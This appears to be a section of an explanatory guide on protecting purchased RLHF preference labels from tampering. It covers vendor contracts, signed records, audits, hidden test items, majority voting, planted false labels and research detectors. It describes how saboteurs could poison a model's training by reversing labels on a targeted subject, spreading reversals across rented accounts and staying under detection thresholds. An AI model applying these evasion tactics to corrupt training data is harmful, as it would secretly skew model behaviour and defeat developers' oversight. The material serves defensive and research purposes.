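Reviewers often come from the same pool as annotators. In *Training large language models on my loved ones' data*, circe describes a student who wrote mathematics problems for Outlier, where other mathematicians on the platform had to approve every prompt and answer. Half the tasks workers received were these reviews, which paid $25 an hour instead of $50.

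A shared pool isn't necessarily dangerous. If the vendor assigns reviews at random among the 400 annotators, a malicious annotator's label has about a 2% chance of being reviewed by another of the ten malicious annotators. The risk is much greater if a team reviews its own members' work or if reviewers can choose what to review. The buyer should therefore require that reviewers work for a different team or employer and judge the answers before they see the first label. A reviewer who disagrees with the first label should send the comparison to a third person instead of overwriting the label.

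### Signed records

A provenance record shows who submitted a label, when, and under which version of the instructions. A vendor can take four steps to make these records hard to falsify.

1. When an annotator submits a label, the software creates an entry with the annotator's code, the task, the label, the time and the version of the instructions.
2. The software signs the entry with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can verify the signature but can't forge a new one.
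3. It computes a short code from the entry and the code before it. In symbols, hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁, entryₙ), where H is a hash function, the kind of calculation that produces a checksum.
4. Every day, the vendor sends the latest code to the customer.

Suppose somebody changes entry 40,000 in a file of 100,000. Its code no longer matches, and neither do the 60,000 codes after it. An administrator with the private key could sign the changed entry and recompute the codes, but the new codes wouldn't match the ones the customer already has. In practice, the record is therefore append-only, meaning the vendor can add entries but can't secretly change old ones. To correct a label, the vendor adds a new entry that refers to the original.

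The evidence a signature provides depends on who holds the key. If each annotator has a key on their own device, the signature links the label to that device. If the vendor's server signs every entry, the signature shows only that the server attributed the label to a particular account, and someone who controls the server could create false entries with valid signatures. Neither arrangement reveals whether the account holder has rented out the account or device.

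With good identity checks, signed records can prove who made a label and that nobody changed it later. But like ordinary logs and checksums, they can't prove that the label was made honestly. All 500 reversals in the invented batch would have valid signatures. The records become useful once something else raises suspicion. For example, a developer who finds 20 false labels can look up which accounts submitted them and hold back those accounts' other labels before training.

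### Instructions, subcontractors and suspicions

The buyer should approve every version of the instructions before annotators see it, except for spelling corrections. Approval has to cover training sessions as well as the written document. The student in circe's essay attended two hours of onboarding and an hour-long webinar before starting work. A manager could use a session like that to tell annotators which answers to prefer, without changing the written instructions. The buyer can guard against this by joining some sessions unannounced, or by asking a few annotators what their managers have told them.

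Even the annotators may not know which company they work for. Brookings' *Reimagining the future of data and AI labor in the Global South* cites an investigation that found some Kenyan annotators on Remotasks did not know that Scale AI owned the platform. The contract should therefore require the vendor to name every company that engages annotators for the project, including its own subsidiaries, and to get the buyer's consent before adding another.

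A vendor can't disclose a subcontractor it doesn't know about. AlgorithmWatch describes "chain lengthening", in which work passes from official subcontractors to the black market. To limit this, the vendor should require the same identity checks of every subcontractor.

Large developers are well placed to insist on these terms. Tech Policy Press's *Data work is too secretive. Big Tech should be held accountable* reports that Amazon has 18 suppliers of data work, while a single large customer can account for 48% of a supplier's profits. A small buyer has less influence and may have to choose a vendor that already discloses its subcontractors.

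The vendor should have to report tampering as soon as it suspects it, because proof may come only after the developer has trained on the labels. To stop the vendor from calling every case a quality problem, the contract can define suspicion by specific events, such as suspending an account for fraud, finding an unexplained change to a finished label, or seeing disagreement on a subject exceed an agreed limit. Three working days is a reasonable deadline for reporting. Outlier told AlgorithmWatch that it investigates suspicious accounts and deactivates them as necessary, but a customer also needs a list of the labels those accounts delivered. The contract shouldn't penalise a vendor for promptly reporting a problem it found itself, or the vendor will have a reason not to look for problems.

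### Four ways to have the controls examined

| Route | What it concludes | Who may rely on it | When it suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 with processing integrity | An opinion on whether controls meet the vendor's commitments to customers | The vendor, and customers who understand the system | A vendor with many customers and an existing SOC 2 report |
| SOC for Supply Chain | An opinion on whether controls are effective enough to meet the product's specifications | The vendor, and customers who understand the system | A ready-made dataset sold to several developers |
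| Agreed-upon procedures | The results of specified tests, with no opinion | Named parties, or anyone if the report is for general use | One buyer with precise questions |
| Customer's own audit | Whatever the customer finds, including whether labels look wrong | Normally the customer alone | Sensitive subjects, or a serious suspicion |

A SOC 2 report that covers processing integrity is the easiest to get from a vendor that already has a Security report. The vendor should promise all its customers the eight controls and a stated accuracy for each subject. The promises should go to all customers because, as the AICPA notes, accountants generally don't use the trust services criteria to report on compliance with contracts. Signed records fit well because the points of focus for processing integrity already suggest keeping complete and accurate records of inputs, processing, outputs and storage.

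The AICPA created the SOC for Supply Chain examination in 2020 for companies that produce, manufacture or distribute goods. EY's *AICPA issues criteria for describing and reporting on controls* (2020) explains that the company describes its production system and controls, and an accountant judges whether the controls were effective enough to achieve the system's main objectives. These objectives can include making a product that meets its specifications. If a vendor treats a dataset as the product, one specification could be that at least 90% of labels on every subject agree with an expert's judgement. The AICPA's examples of commitments a company might make include the US drug regulator's rules on electronic records and signatures, so a promise to keep signed records wouldn't be unusual. The AICPA's guide (2020) also has sections on describing incidents and significant risks, both of which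 would interest a label buyer.

An accountant may not agree that a dataset is a product. AICPA's *SOC for Supply Chain* guide is for producers, manufacturers and distributors, and a vendor that labels each customer's own prompts looks more like a service company. The case for calling a dataset a product is stronger if the vendor makes it once and sells it to several developers. Even then, the opinion would be about controls, and the model wording in *Illustrative Accountant's Report for a SOC for Supply Chain Examination* refers to the same "reasonable assurance" as a SOC 2 opinion. Coalfire, a security assessment firm, lists both reports as restricted to people who understand the system well enough.

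In an agreed-upon procedures engagement, the accountant carries out an exact list of tests and reports what they found. The accountant gives no assurance, opinion or conclusion (IFAC, *Agreed-Upon Procedures Engagements*, 2020), so readers draw their own conclusions. A label buyer can learn more from this report than from a SOC 2 report, even though it may sound weaker. A finding such as "We compared 60 labels with the signed records and found two that did not match" is more useful than a favourable opinion on controls in general.

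A vendor that hires the accountant could choose easy tests. Under the revised American rules, only the hiring party has to agree to the procedures, although the accountant can also ask the report's intended users to agree (EY, 2019). According to the Journal of Accountancy, the hiring party must also acknowledge that the procedures suit their purpose, and the accountant may issue the report for general use or restrict it. The buyer should therefore hire the accountant itself, or make its written approval of the tests a condition of the contract.

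Accountants can also examine the description of a dataset. EY's *AICPA issues criteria for describing a set of data* (2020) explains that an accountant can give an opinion on the description or report on agreed-upon procedures, and that the criteria can apply to purchased data. The description has to cover much the same details as the point of focus on data under PI1.1. The accountant judges the data against that description, so its wording matters. If the vendor describes its labels as "the choices annotators recorded", all 500 falsified labels fit that description, but if it describes them as honest judgements with a measured error rate for each subject, the accountant has to ask what evidence supports that.

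The customer's own audit is the only one of the four routes that routinely lets the customer's specialists judge the labels. They can also change the tests when they find something suspicious. The audit takes a lot of staff time, and the vendor has to agree to it in advance, so the contract should state how often the customer may audit, how much notice it must give and which records it may copy. For a custom project, the best combination is probably an agreed-upon procedures report on the controls and a small customer audit of the labels.

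### A sample commitment and its test

A useful commitment is specific enough for someone to find that the vendor broke it. This one covers second opinions:

*For each subject named in the contract, we will select 10% of the comparisons at random after annotators have submitted them. A second annotator, who works for a different company and cannot see the first label, will judge each one. We will report the rate of disagreement on every subject with each delivery. If it exceeds 25% on any subject, we will tell the customer within three working days and hold back that subject's labels.*

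The right limit depends on how often honest annotators disagree. If each is right 90% of the time and they make mistakes independently, two of them will disagree on about 18% of comparisons. If someone reverses a quarter of the first labels, the figure rises to about 34%. A limit of 25% is therefore suited to catching the kind of concentrated attack that random assignment should prevent, in case the assignment fails.

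The matching test has four steps:

1. Recalculate the disagreement rate for each subject from the signed records, and compare it with the rate the vendor reported.
2. Choose 60 second judgements at random. For each, check that the software selected the comparison after the first annotator had submitted it, that the second annotator worked for a different company, and that their account could not open the first label.
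3. List every subject that exceeded 25%, with the date the vendor calculated the rate, the date it told the customer and whether it held back the labels.
4. Report every exception, including minor ones.

If 5% of the second judgements broke the rules, a sample of 60 would have about a 95% chance of including at least one of them. An accountant can follow these steps exactly in an agreed-upon procedures engagement. In a SOC 2 or SOC for Supply Chain examination, the accountant designs the tests, so the customer can only ask the vendor to adopt the commitment and then check how the accountant tested it. In its own audit, the customer can add a fifth step, in which its specialists rejudge a sample of the comparisons, including some on which both annotators agreed.

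## Testing the delivered labels

Besides checking the vendor's controls, the buyer can test the labels directly. It can audit a random sample, hide test items in the annotators' work, have several people judge the same comparison, or plant false labels to see whether the vendor's reviewers catch them. The calculations below use the invented batch of 100,000 comparisons, in which ten of the 400 annotators reversed a total of 500 labels.

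### A random audit

In an audit, the buyer's specialists judge a random sample of comparisons without seeing the vendor's labels, then compare the two sets of answers. Let p be the share of falsified labels, here 0.005. All n labels in a sample are genuine with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so the sample contains at least one falsified label with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For a 95% chance, n must be at least ln 0.05 / ln 0.995, which rounds up to 598 labels.

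That is cheap, but the specialists won't know which labels were falsified. A sample of 598 will contain three falsified labels on average. It will also contain about 30 honest disagreements if the specialists normally disagree with honest annotators on 5% of comparisons, or about 150 if they disagree on 25%.

The specialists can instead count the disagreements and ask whether there are too many. NIST's *Sample sizes required* gives a formula for the number of items to check:

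n = [(1.645 × √(d₀(1 − d₀)) + 0.842 × √(d₁(1 − d₁))) / (d₁ − d₀)]²

Here d₀ is the normal rate of disagreement and d₁ is the rate in a batch with falsified labels. The 1.645 limits false alarms to 5% of honest batches, and the 0.842 gives an 80% chance of detecting the rise. This version assumes the buyer already knows d₀, and it does not correct for sampling from a finite batch.

If the 500 falsified labels raise the disagreement rate from 5% to 5.5%, the specialists have to check about 12,100 labels. If the rate rises from 25% to 25.5%, they have to check about 46,600. These figures are too low for most attacks, because they assume that the specialists would have agreed with all 500 labels before the annotator reversed them. Reversing a label that the specialists would have disputed adds an agreement, so the expected rise is p(1 − 2d₀) rather than p.

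| Normal disagreement | Labels to check if the specialists would have agreed with all 500 | Labels to check if some reversals hit disputed labels |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 12,100 (rise to 5.5%) | 14,900 (rise to 5.45%) |
| 25% | 46,600 (rise to 25.5%) | 186,000 (rise to 25.25%) |

The last figure is larger than the batch of 100,000 labels. Even if specialists checked every label, they would have only about a 57% chance of noticing the rise, because the number of honest disagreements varies by chance between batches.

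If all 500 reversals fall in one subject with 2,000 comparisons, however, disagreement there rises from 25% to 37.5%. About 80 labels from that subject are then enough to detect the increase with the same error limits. The buyer should therefore focus most of its audit on the sensitive subjects named in its target.

### How often honest annotators disagree

The published figures for preference labels are much closer to 25% than to 5%. *TaP* (2025), a paper on generating preference data automatically, reports that human annotators agreed on nearly 80% of 300 samples, above the 60% to 75% it gives for comparison. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) examined MultiPref, a dataset in which four people judged each of 10,000 pairs of answers, and found diverging preferences in about 39% of the pairs. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.268 in MultiPref and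 0.389 in HelpSteer2, an Nvidia dataset.

Some of this disagreement is legitimate, since two careful people can want different things from an answer. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) points out that preference data has no true label to check an annotator against, so the usual quality control methods don't carry over. But even if every comparison had a right answer, the error rates would be high. Two annotators who each make independent mistakes at a rate e disagree on 2e(1 − e) of comparisons, so 80% agreement means each is wrong about 11% of the time, and 60% agreement means about 28%. A 5% error rate is plausible only for tasks with a clear answer, such as whether code runs.

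Ties account for much of the disagreement between annotators. *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* (2024) compared trained internal experts with annotators hired from the general public on 209 pairs of answers. Both groups could rate the two answers as equally good. They gave the same verdict on 70% of pairs and opposite verdicts on only 4.5%. On the rest, one group chose a tie and the other preferred one of the answers.

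A buyer can use this by allowing ties and counting only opposite verdicts. Suppose the 500 falsified labels would otherwise have matched the specialists' verdict 70% of the time and opposed it 4.5% of the time. Reversing them would raise the overall rate of opposite verdicts from 4.5% to about 4.8%. Detecting that increase would take roughly 25,000 labels, far fewer than 186,000 but still too many for specialists to check by hand.

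An AI model could judge the whole batch cheaply. In *TaP*, agreement between people and language models was around 80% and reached 90.33% in the best case. At 10% disagreement, the formula gives a sample size of about 35,000 labels, which a model can easily judge. The weakness is that the test assumes the buyer knows the normal disagreement rate. Tampering is expected to raise that rate by only 0.4 percentage points, and a slightly harder mix of prompts could move it by more than that without any tampering.

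### Hidden test items

Vendors can use hidden test items to look for dishonest annotators rather than unusual batches. Suppose each annotator answers 20 of them, honest annotators get 5% wrong on average, and the vendor flags anyone with four or more errors. The chance that an honest annotator makes exactly k errors is C(20, k) × 0.05ᵏ × 0.95²⁰⁻ᵏ, where C(20, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from 20. Adding the chances for zero to three errors gives 98.4%, so the vendor flags 1.6% of honest annotators.

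A malicious annotator who also falsifies a fifth of the test items gets about 25% of them wrong, and the same calculation gives a 77% chance of a flag. (If reversing a label sometimes corrects an honest mistake, the error rate is 23% and the chance is about 71%.) At 77%, the vendor would flag about eight of the ten malicious annotators and six of the 390 honest ones. Nearly half of the flagged people would be innocent, so a flag is enough reason to investigate someone but not to dismiss them.

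These results depend on test items with clear answers. If honest annotators got 10% of the items wrong instead of 5%, the vendor would flag 52 honest annotators. In *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025) recommend items that have near-certain answers and look like ordinary tasks. They run the comparisons through a reward model and pick those on which it is most confident. In most of the six datasets they tested, when they looked at the 10% of examples with the highest confidence, the model matched the human label over 90% of the time. Some of the selected items could still be wrong, so they suggest that experts check them.

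Liu and colleagues also tested their realistic items on 90 paid annotators and compared them with obvious attention checks such as "Please select the first option". Annotators who answered all the realistic items correctly did better on the ordinary tasks than those who didn't, and this gap was wider than the one between annotators who passed the attention checks and those who failed. The experiment measured carelessness, because nobody in it was trying to falsify labels.

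*The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (2021) repeats a rule of thumb from earlier research that the number of items should be the square root of the number of labels a person provides. For 250 labels, that is about 16 items, so 20 is reasonable.

The subjects the items cover matter more than the number of items. If none of the 20 items covers the subject a malicious annotator is targeting, the chance of flagging that annotator falls to 1.6%, the same as for an honest one. *LLM Misalignment via Adversarial RLHF Platforms* (2025) describes this kind of attack, in which a dishonest training platform reverses some or all of the comparisons on one topic.

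The remedy takes few test items if the attacker reverses every label on the targeted subject. Such an annotator would get two test items on that subject both wrong about 90% of the time (0.95²), while an honest one would do so 0.25% of the time, or about one person in 390. Someone who reverses only a fifth of the labels on the subject would usually go undetected with two items.

Annotators can also learn to recognise the test items. Checco, Bates and Demartini show in *Adversarial Attacks on Crowdsourcing Quality Control* that a group of workers acting together can exploit the limited size of any set of test items. *Towards AI-Empowered Crowdsourcing* (2022) describes the same weakness in a method that finds fake accounts by grouping workers with similar answers and then checking the groups with test items. The vendor should therefore draw on a large pool of items, replace them often, and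 keep the answers away from anyone who labels.

Adding test items helps less than ordinary statistics suggest if annotators know the rule for passing. Liu and colleagues model an annotator who wants a bonus for as little effort as possible. When effort is fixed, the uncertainty in the test's result shrinks exponentially as the number of items, n, grows. When annotators lower their effort until they only just pass, it shrinks about as fast as 1/√(n log n), so going from 20 items to 80 cuts the uncertainty by a little over half.

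A saboteur could use the same tactic. If each malicious annotator reversed only 5% of their labels, the chance of a flag would be about 12%. It would take 40 such annotators to falsify 500 labels. Recruiting that many people would be hard, but one person could plausibly rent that many accounts.

### Redundant labelling

With redundant labelling, the vendor gives each comparison to three annotators and keeps the majority's choice. If software picks the annotators at random and 2.5% of them collude, the chance that at least two of the three collude is 3 × 0.025² × 0.975 + 0.025³, or about 0.18%. The ten colluding annotators would control the result of about 184 comparisons in the batch.

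That figure understates the risk, because a single malicious vote also decides the result whenever the two honest annotators disagree. The table assumes that each of the ten still reverses a fifth of their judgements and that honest mistakes are independent.

| Honest error rate | Extra wrong labels with one judgement per comparison | Extra wrong results with a majority of three |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 450 | 134 |
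| 25% | 250 | 282 |

When honest annotators are usually right, majority voting removes most of the damage. When they are wrong a quarter of the time, it gives no protection against the ten malicious annotators, because two honest annotators split on 37.5% of comparisons and each malicious annotator now casts 750 votes instead of 250. Majority voting still improves the data overall by cutting ordinary errors from 25% to 15.6%.

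This calculation assumes that each account belongs to a different person and that comparisons are assigned at random. Someone who runs 40 of the 400 accounts would hold a majority on 2.8% of comparisons. A dishonest manager who chose who judged what could assign the ten annotators in pairs, so that their 7,500 judgements controlled 3,750 comparisons, about 20 times as many as under random assignment. A dishonest vendor could write all three judgements itself. The calculation is therefore valid only with the identity checks and assignment logs in the contract.

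Researchers have looked for voting rules that are harder to corrupt than a simple majority. *Data Poisoning Attacks and Defenses to Crowdsourcing Systems* (2021) attacked methods that estimate numerical values from many workers' answers, and caused large errors when 10% of the workers were malicious. It then tested two defences that substantially reduced the errors. One takes a median of weighted averages, and the other removes the workers with the most suspicious influence on the result. *Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents* (2016) covers cases where most raters are unreliable, collude and know how the reliable ones behave. Its method can still pick out items that are nearly as good as the best ones, but only if the buyer also makes a small number of judgements. Any voting rule needs such judgements if the honest annotators may be outnumbered.

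Second judgements are more useful for identifying malicious annotators than for outvoting them. Suppose an AI model judges all 100,000 comparisons and disagrees with honest annotators 20% of the time. It will disagree with each of the ten malicious annotators on about 32% of their 250 labels. Flagging everyone with a disagreement rate above 26% would catch about 98% of malicious annotators and wrongly flag about 1% of honest ones. Comparing annotators' disagreement rates is less sensitive to a change in the prompts, because random assignment gives everyone much the same mix. It also works when the reversed labels are all in one subject, provided the model is competent in that subject.

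The test would be less accurate with real annotators. If honest annotators' rates varied around the 20% average with a standard deviation of five percentage points, a cutoff that flagged 1% of them would catch only about 43% of the malicious annotators. The buyer should use a model that it did not train on the same vendor's labels, since a model trained on those labels could have learned the false preferences.

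### Planted tampering

A customer can also test the vendor's reviewers by planting false labels in the work they check, with the agreement of a senior manager at the vendor who doesn't run the review team. The false labels should come from test accounts so that no real annotator gets the blame. The customer keeps a list of these labels and removes every one before training.

If the reviewers catch 59 out of 59, the result supports a catch rate of at least 95%, at the usual 95% confidence level. If their true rate were exactly 95%, they would catch all 59 with probability 0.95⁵⁹, or 4.8%, and a lower rate would make a perfect score even less likely. If they miss one, the customer needs 92 catches out of 93 to support the same claim.

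The claim covers only the kind of tampering the customer planted. Reviewers who catch 59 reversals between a working program and a broken one may miss reversals between two plausible medical answers. The 59 planted labels should also come from several accounts and arrive on different days, because a reviewer who notices one strange account could find all its labels at once.

Many vendors review only a sample of labels. If reviewers see 10% of them, they will see only about six of 59 labels planted at random. The customer should instead put all 59 in the review queue and multiply the catch rate by the share of labels normally reviewed. At 10% reviewed, a 95% catch rate in review means catching about 9.5% of such labels overall. The customer should also count how many ordinary labels the reviewers rejected, since a team that rejects a third of all labels will catch many planted ones by chance.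 It should also check whether the reviewers reported a suspicious account or only corrected the labels, because correcting the labels alone leaves a malicious annotator at work.

### Research on finding false labels

Some researchers try to find individual false labels from their effect on the trained model, rather than flag people. In *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, Min, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model on the preference labels they wanted to check and collected a small set of comparisons that they trusted. For each training label, they estimated how much giving it slightly more weight would worsen the model's predictions on the trusted set, then flagged the labels with the largest estimated harm.

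One test of the method used 15,000 comparisons from Anthropic's public helpfulness data, with 6.56% of the labels flipped to favour long answers. In a separate test, 4.17% were flipped to favour flattering answers. The chance that a flipped label scored as more suspicious than an unflipped one (AUC) was 0.80 for length and 0.711 for flattery, where guessing would give 0.5. Other scoring methods reached about 0.6. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which judged the answers directly, also caught fewer flipped labels than the method did for the same number of false alarms.

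The method also finds real mistakes. When people rechecked the 100 most suspicious labels in the original data, they found 47 wrong, compared with 13 in a random 100. It is also practical, since the computation took about 11 hours for 100,000 comparisons, the size of the invented batch.

But the buyer has to know what to look for. Min and colleagues got their best result for length with a trusted set of short, helpful answers. Using a trusted set from a different dataset lowered the AUC to 0.620. As few as 50 trusted comparisons were enough, so a buyer could have its specialists write a set for each sensitive subject, but the buyer would be much less likely to catch an attack on a subject it had not thought of.

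For category labels, such as those used to train a content filter, *Detecting labeling bias using influence functions* (2026) tested a similar approach on handwritten digits and chest X-rays. Most of the flipped digit labels had high scores, and the flipped X-ray labels tended to score higher than the unflipped ones. *SAFER* (2025) uses interpretable safety-related features inside the reward model to pick out the preference labels that matter most.

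None of these experiments involved an attacker trying to stay hidden, and detectors appear to do much worse when the poison is carefully designed. *The Alignment Illusion* (2025) optimised poisoned preference pairs for models that generate images. The best detectors reached AUCs of 0.657 and 0.670, and caught at most 8.6% of the poisoned pairs while wrongly flagging 5% of the clean ones. At those rates, a detector run on the invented batch would flag at most 43 of the 500 falsified labels, along with 4,975 honest ones. Image data may differ from text, but a buyer shouldn't assume that a detector tested on random or clumsy flips will work against a skilled attacker.

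Another approach limits the damage from false labels without finding them. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) builds on the fact that, for DPO in simple models, reversing a label changes its contribution to the training update by a fixed amount. That amount depends on how different the two answers are, not on which one the annotator chose. A developer can therefore calculate it for every comparison before training, even if some labels are false.

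The developer then sets K, the largest number of false labels it expects, and drops the K comparisons whose reversal would matter most. For the invented batch, K would be at least 500. A milder version keeps every comparison but gives the riskiest ones less weight. Yang and colleagues prove a limit on how far any set of up to K reversals can move the model, so the limit holds even against an attacker who knows the rule. Dropping comparisons also removes honest, informative ones, and the false labels that remain still have some effect. The proofs cover only simple models, though the researchers also ran preliminary experiments on small models of a more realistic kind.

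*Keeping up with dynamic attackers* (2025) calculates a guaranteed limit on the damage from attackers who watch the training and change their poisoned data in response. It tests the method on Nvidia's HelpSteer data with a very simple reward model. Neither guarantee yet covers a full-sized chatbot, so a buyer should treat these methods as an extra precaution after testing the labels.

### A plan for the batch

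The buyer can combine the tests so that each covers a weakness in another. Suppose it chooses ten sensitive subjects with 2,000 comparisons each, and its specialists normally disagree with honest annotators on 25% of the comparisons. The buyer should measure that normal disagreement rate on labels it trusts, because a vendor's earlier batches may contain the same tampering.

1. **During labelling**, every annotator answers 20 hidden test items, two from each sensitive subject. The vendor flags anyone with four or more errors, or with both items wrong in one subject.
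2. **During review**, the buyer plants 59 false labels in the review queue, spread across the sensitive subjects. If the reviewers miss any, the buyer gives the vendor's review no credit and relies on its own tests.
3. **On delivery**, an AI model judges the whole batch, and the buyer flags the accounts with unusually high disagreement.
4. **Before training**, specialists judge 150 random comparisons from each sensitive subject without seeing the labels. At five minutes each, the 1,500 judgements take 125 hours.

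For the last step, the buyer needs a limit on the number of faults. *Attribute Sampling Plans* describes the standard approach from manufacturing, which sets a sample size and an acceptance number, the most faults the sample can contain without the customer refusing the lot. These two numbers protect the customer from bad lots and the supplier from unfair refusals. With a sample of 150 and an acceptance number of 51, a subject with honest labels fails about 0.5% of the time, and a subject in which a quarter of the labels are false fails just under 80% of the time. The false alarm rate has to be this low because the buyer applies the limit ten times, once per subject. At a rate of 5% per subject, a batch with honest labels would have a 40% chance of at least one false alarm.

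| Result | Decision |
|---|---|
| At most 51 disagreements in every subject, and every change to labels or instructions explained | Accept the batch, but have other people relabel everything from flagged accounts |
| 52 or more disagreements in one subject | Hold back that subject, have annotators at another company relabel it, and audit it again |
| 52 or more in two or more subjects | Reject the batch |
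| Unexplained bulk changes, or instructions that differ from the approved version | Reject the batch, whatever the audit found |

Two failed subjects are enough to reject a batch because, if the baseline is right, they would occur in only about one in 900 honestly labeled batches. A wrong baseline or confusing instructions could also cause the failures, but the labels are unfit for training either way.

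The rules would flag roughly 18 of 400 honest accounts by chance, so the vendor should pay those annotators as usual. The test items and the AI comparison together should catch at least eight of the ten malicious annotators on average, if they spread their reversals over every subject. Relabelling the work of those caught would leave at most about 100 falsified labels, around 0.1% of the batch. The plan would probably miss someone with 40 accounts who reversed a dozen labels on each, spread over many subjects, and identity checks are a better defence against that attacker.

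Relabelling is safer than deleting the flagged annotators' work. When Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) removed highly inconsistent annotators in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, the majority verdict on whether content was harmful changed for 18.6% of prompts. Their filter targeted people without stable opinions, not saboteurs, but removing annotators for any reason can change what a model learns from the dataset. If the labels are supposed to represent a population, the new annotators should come from the same groups as the flagged ones.

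An unusual pattern can also come from annotators' working conditions. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that these conditions could affect judgements in a consistent direction, which would look like deliberate bias in the data. Before calling an account malicious, the buyer should compare it with others on the same shift, pay rate and project.

When a vendor resubmits a rejected batch, the specialists should draw a new sample and the vendor should replace the hidden test items. Otherwise, a dishonest vendor could correct only the labels it knows the buyer has checked.
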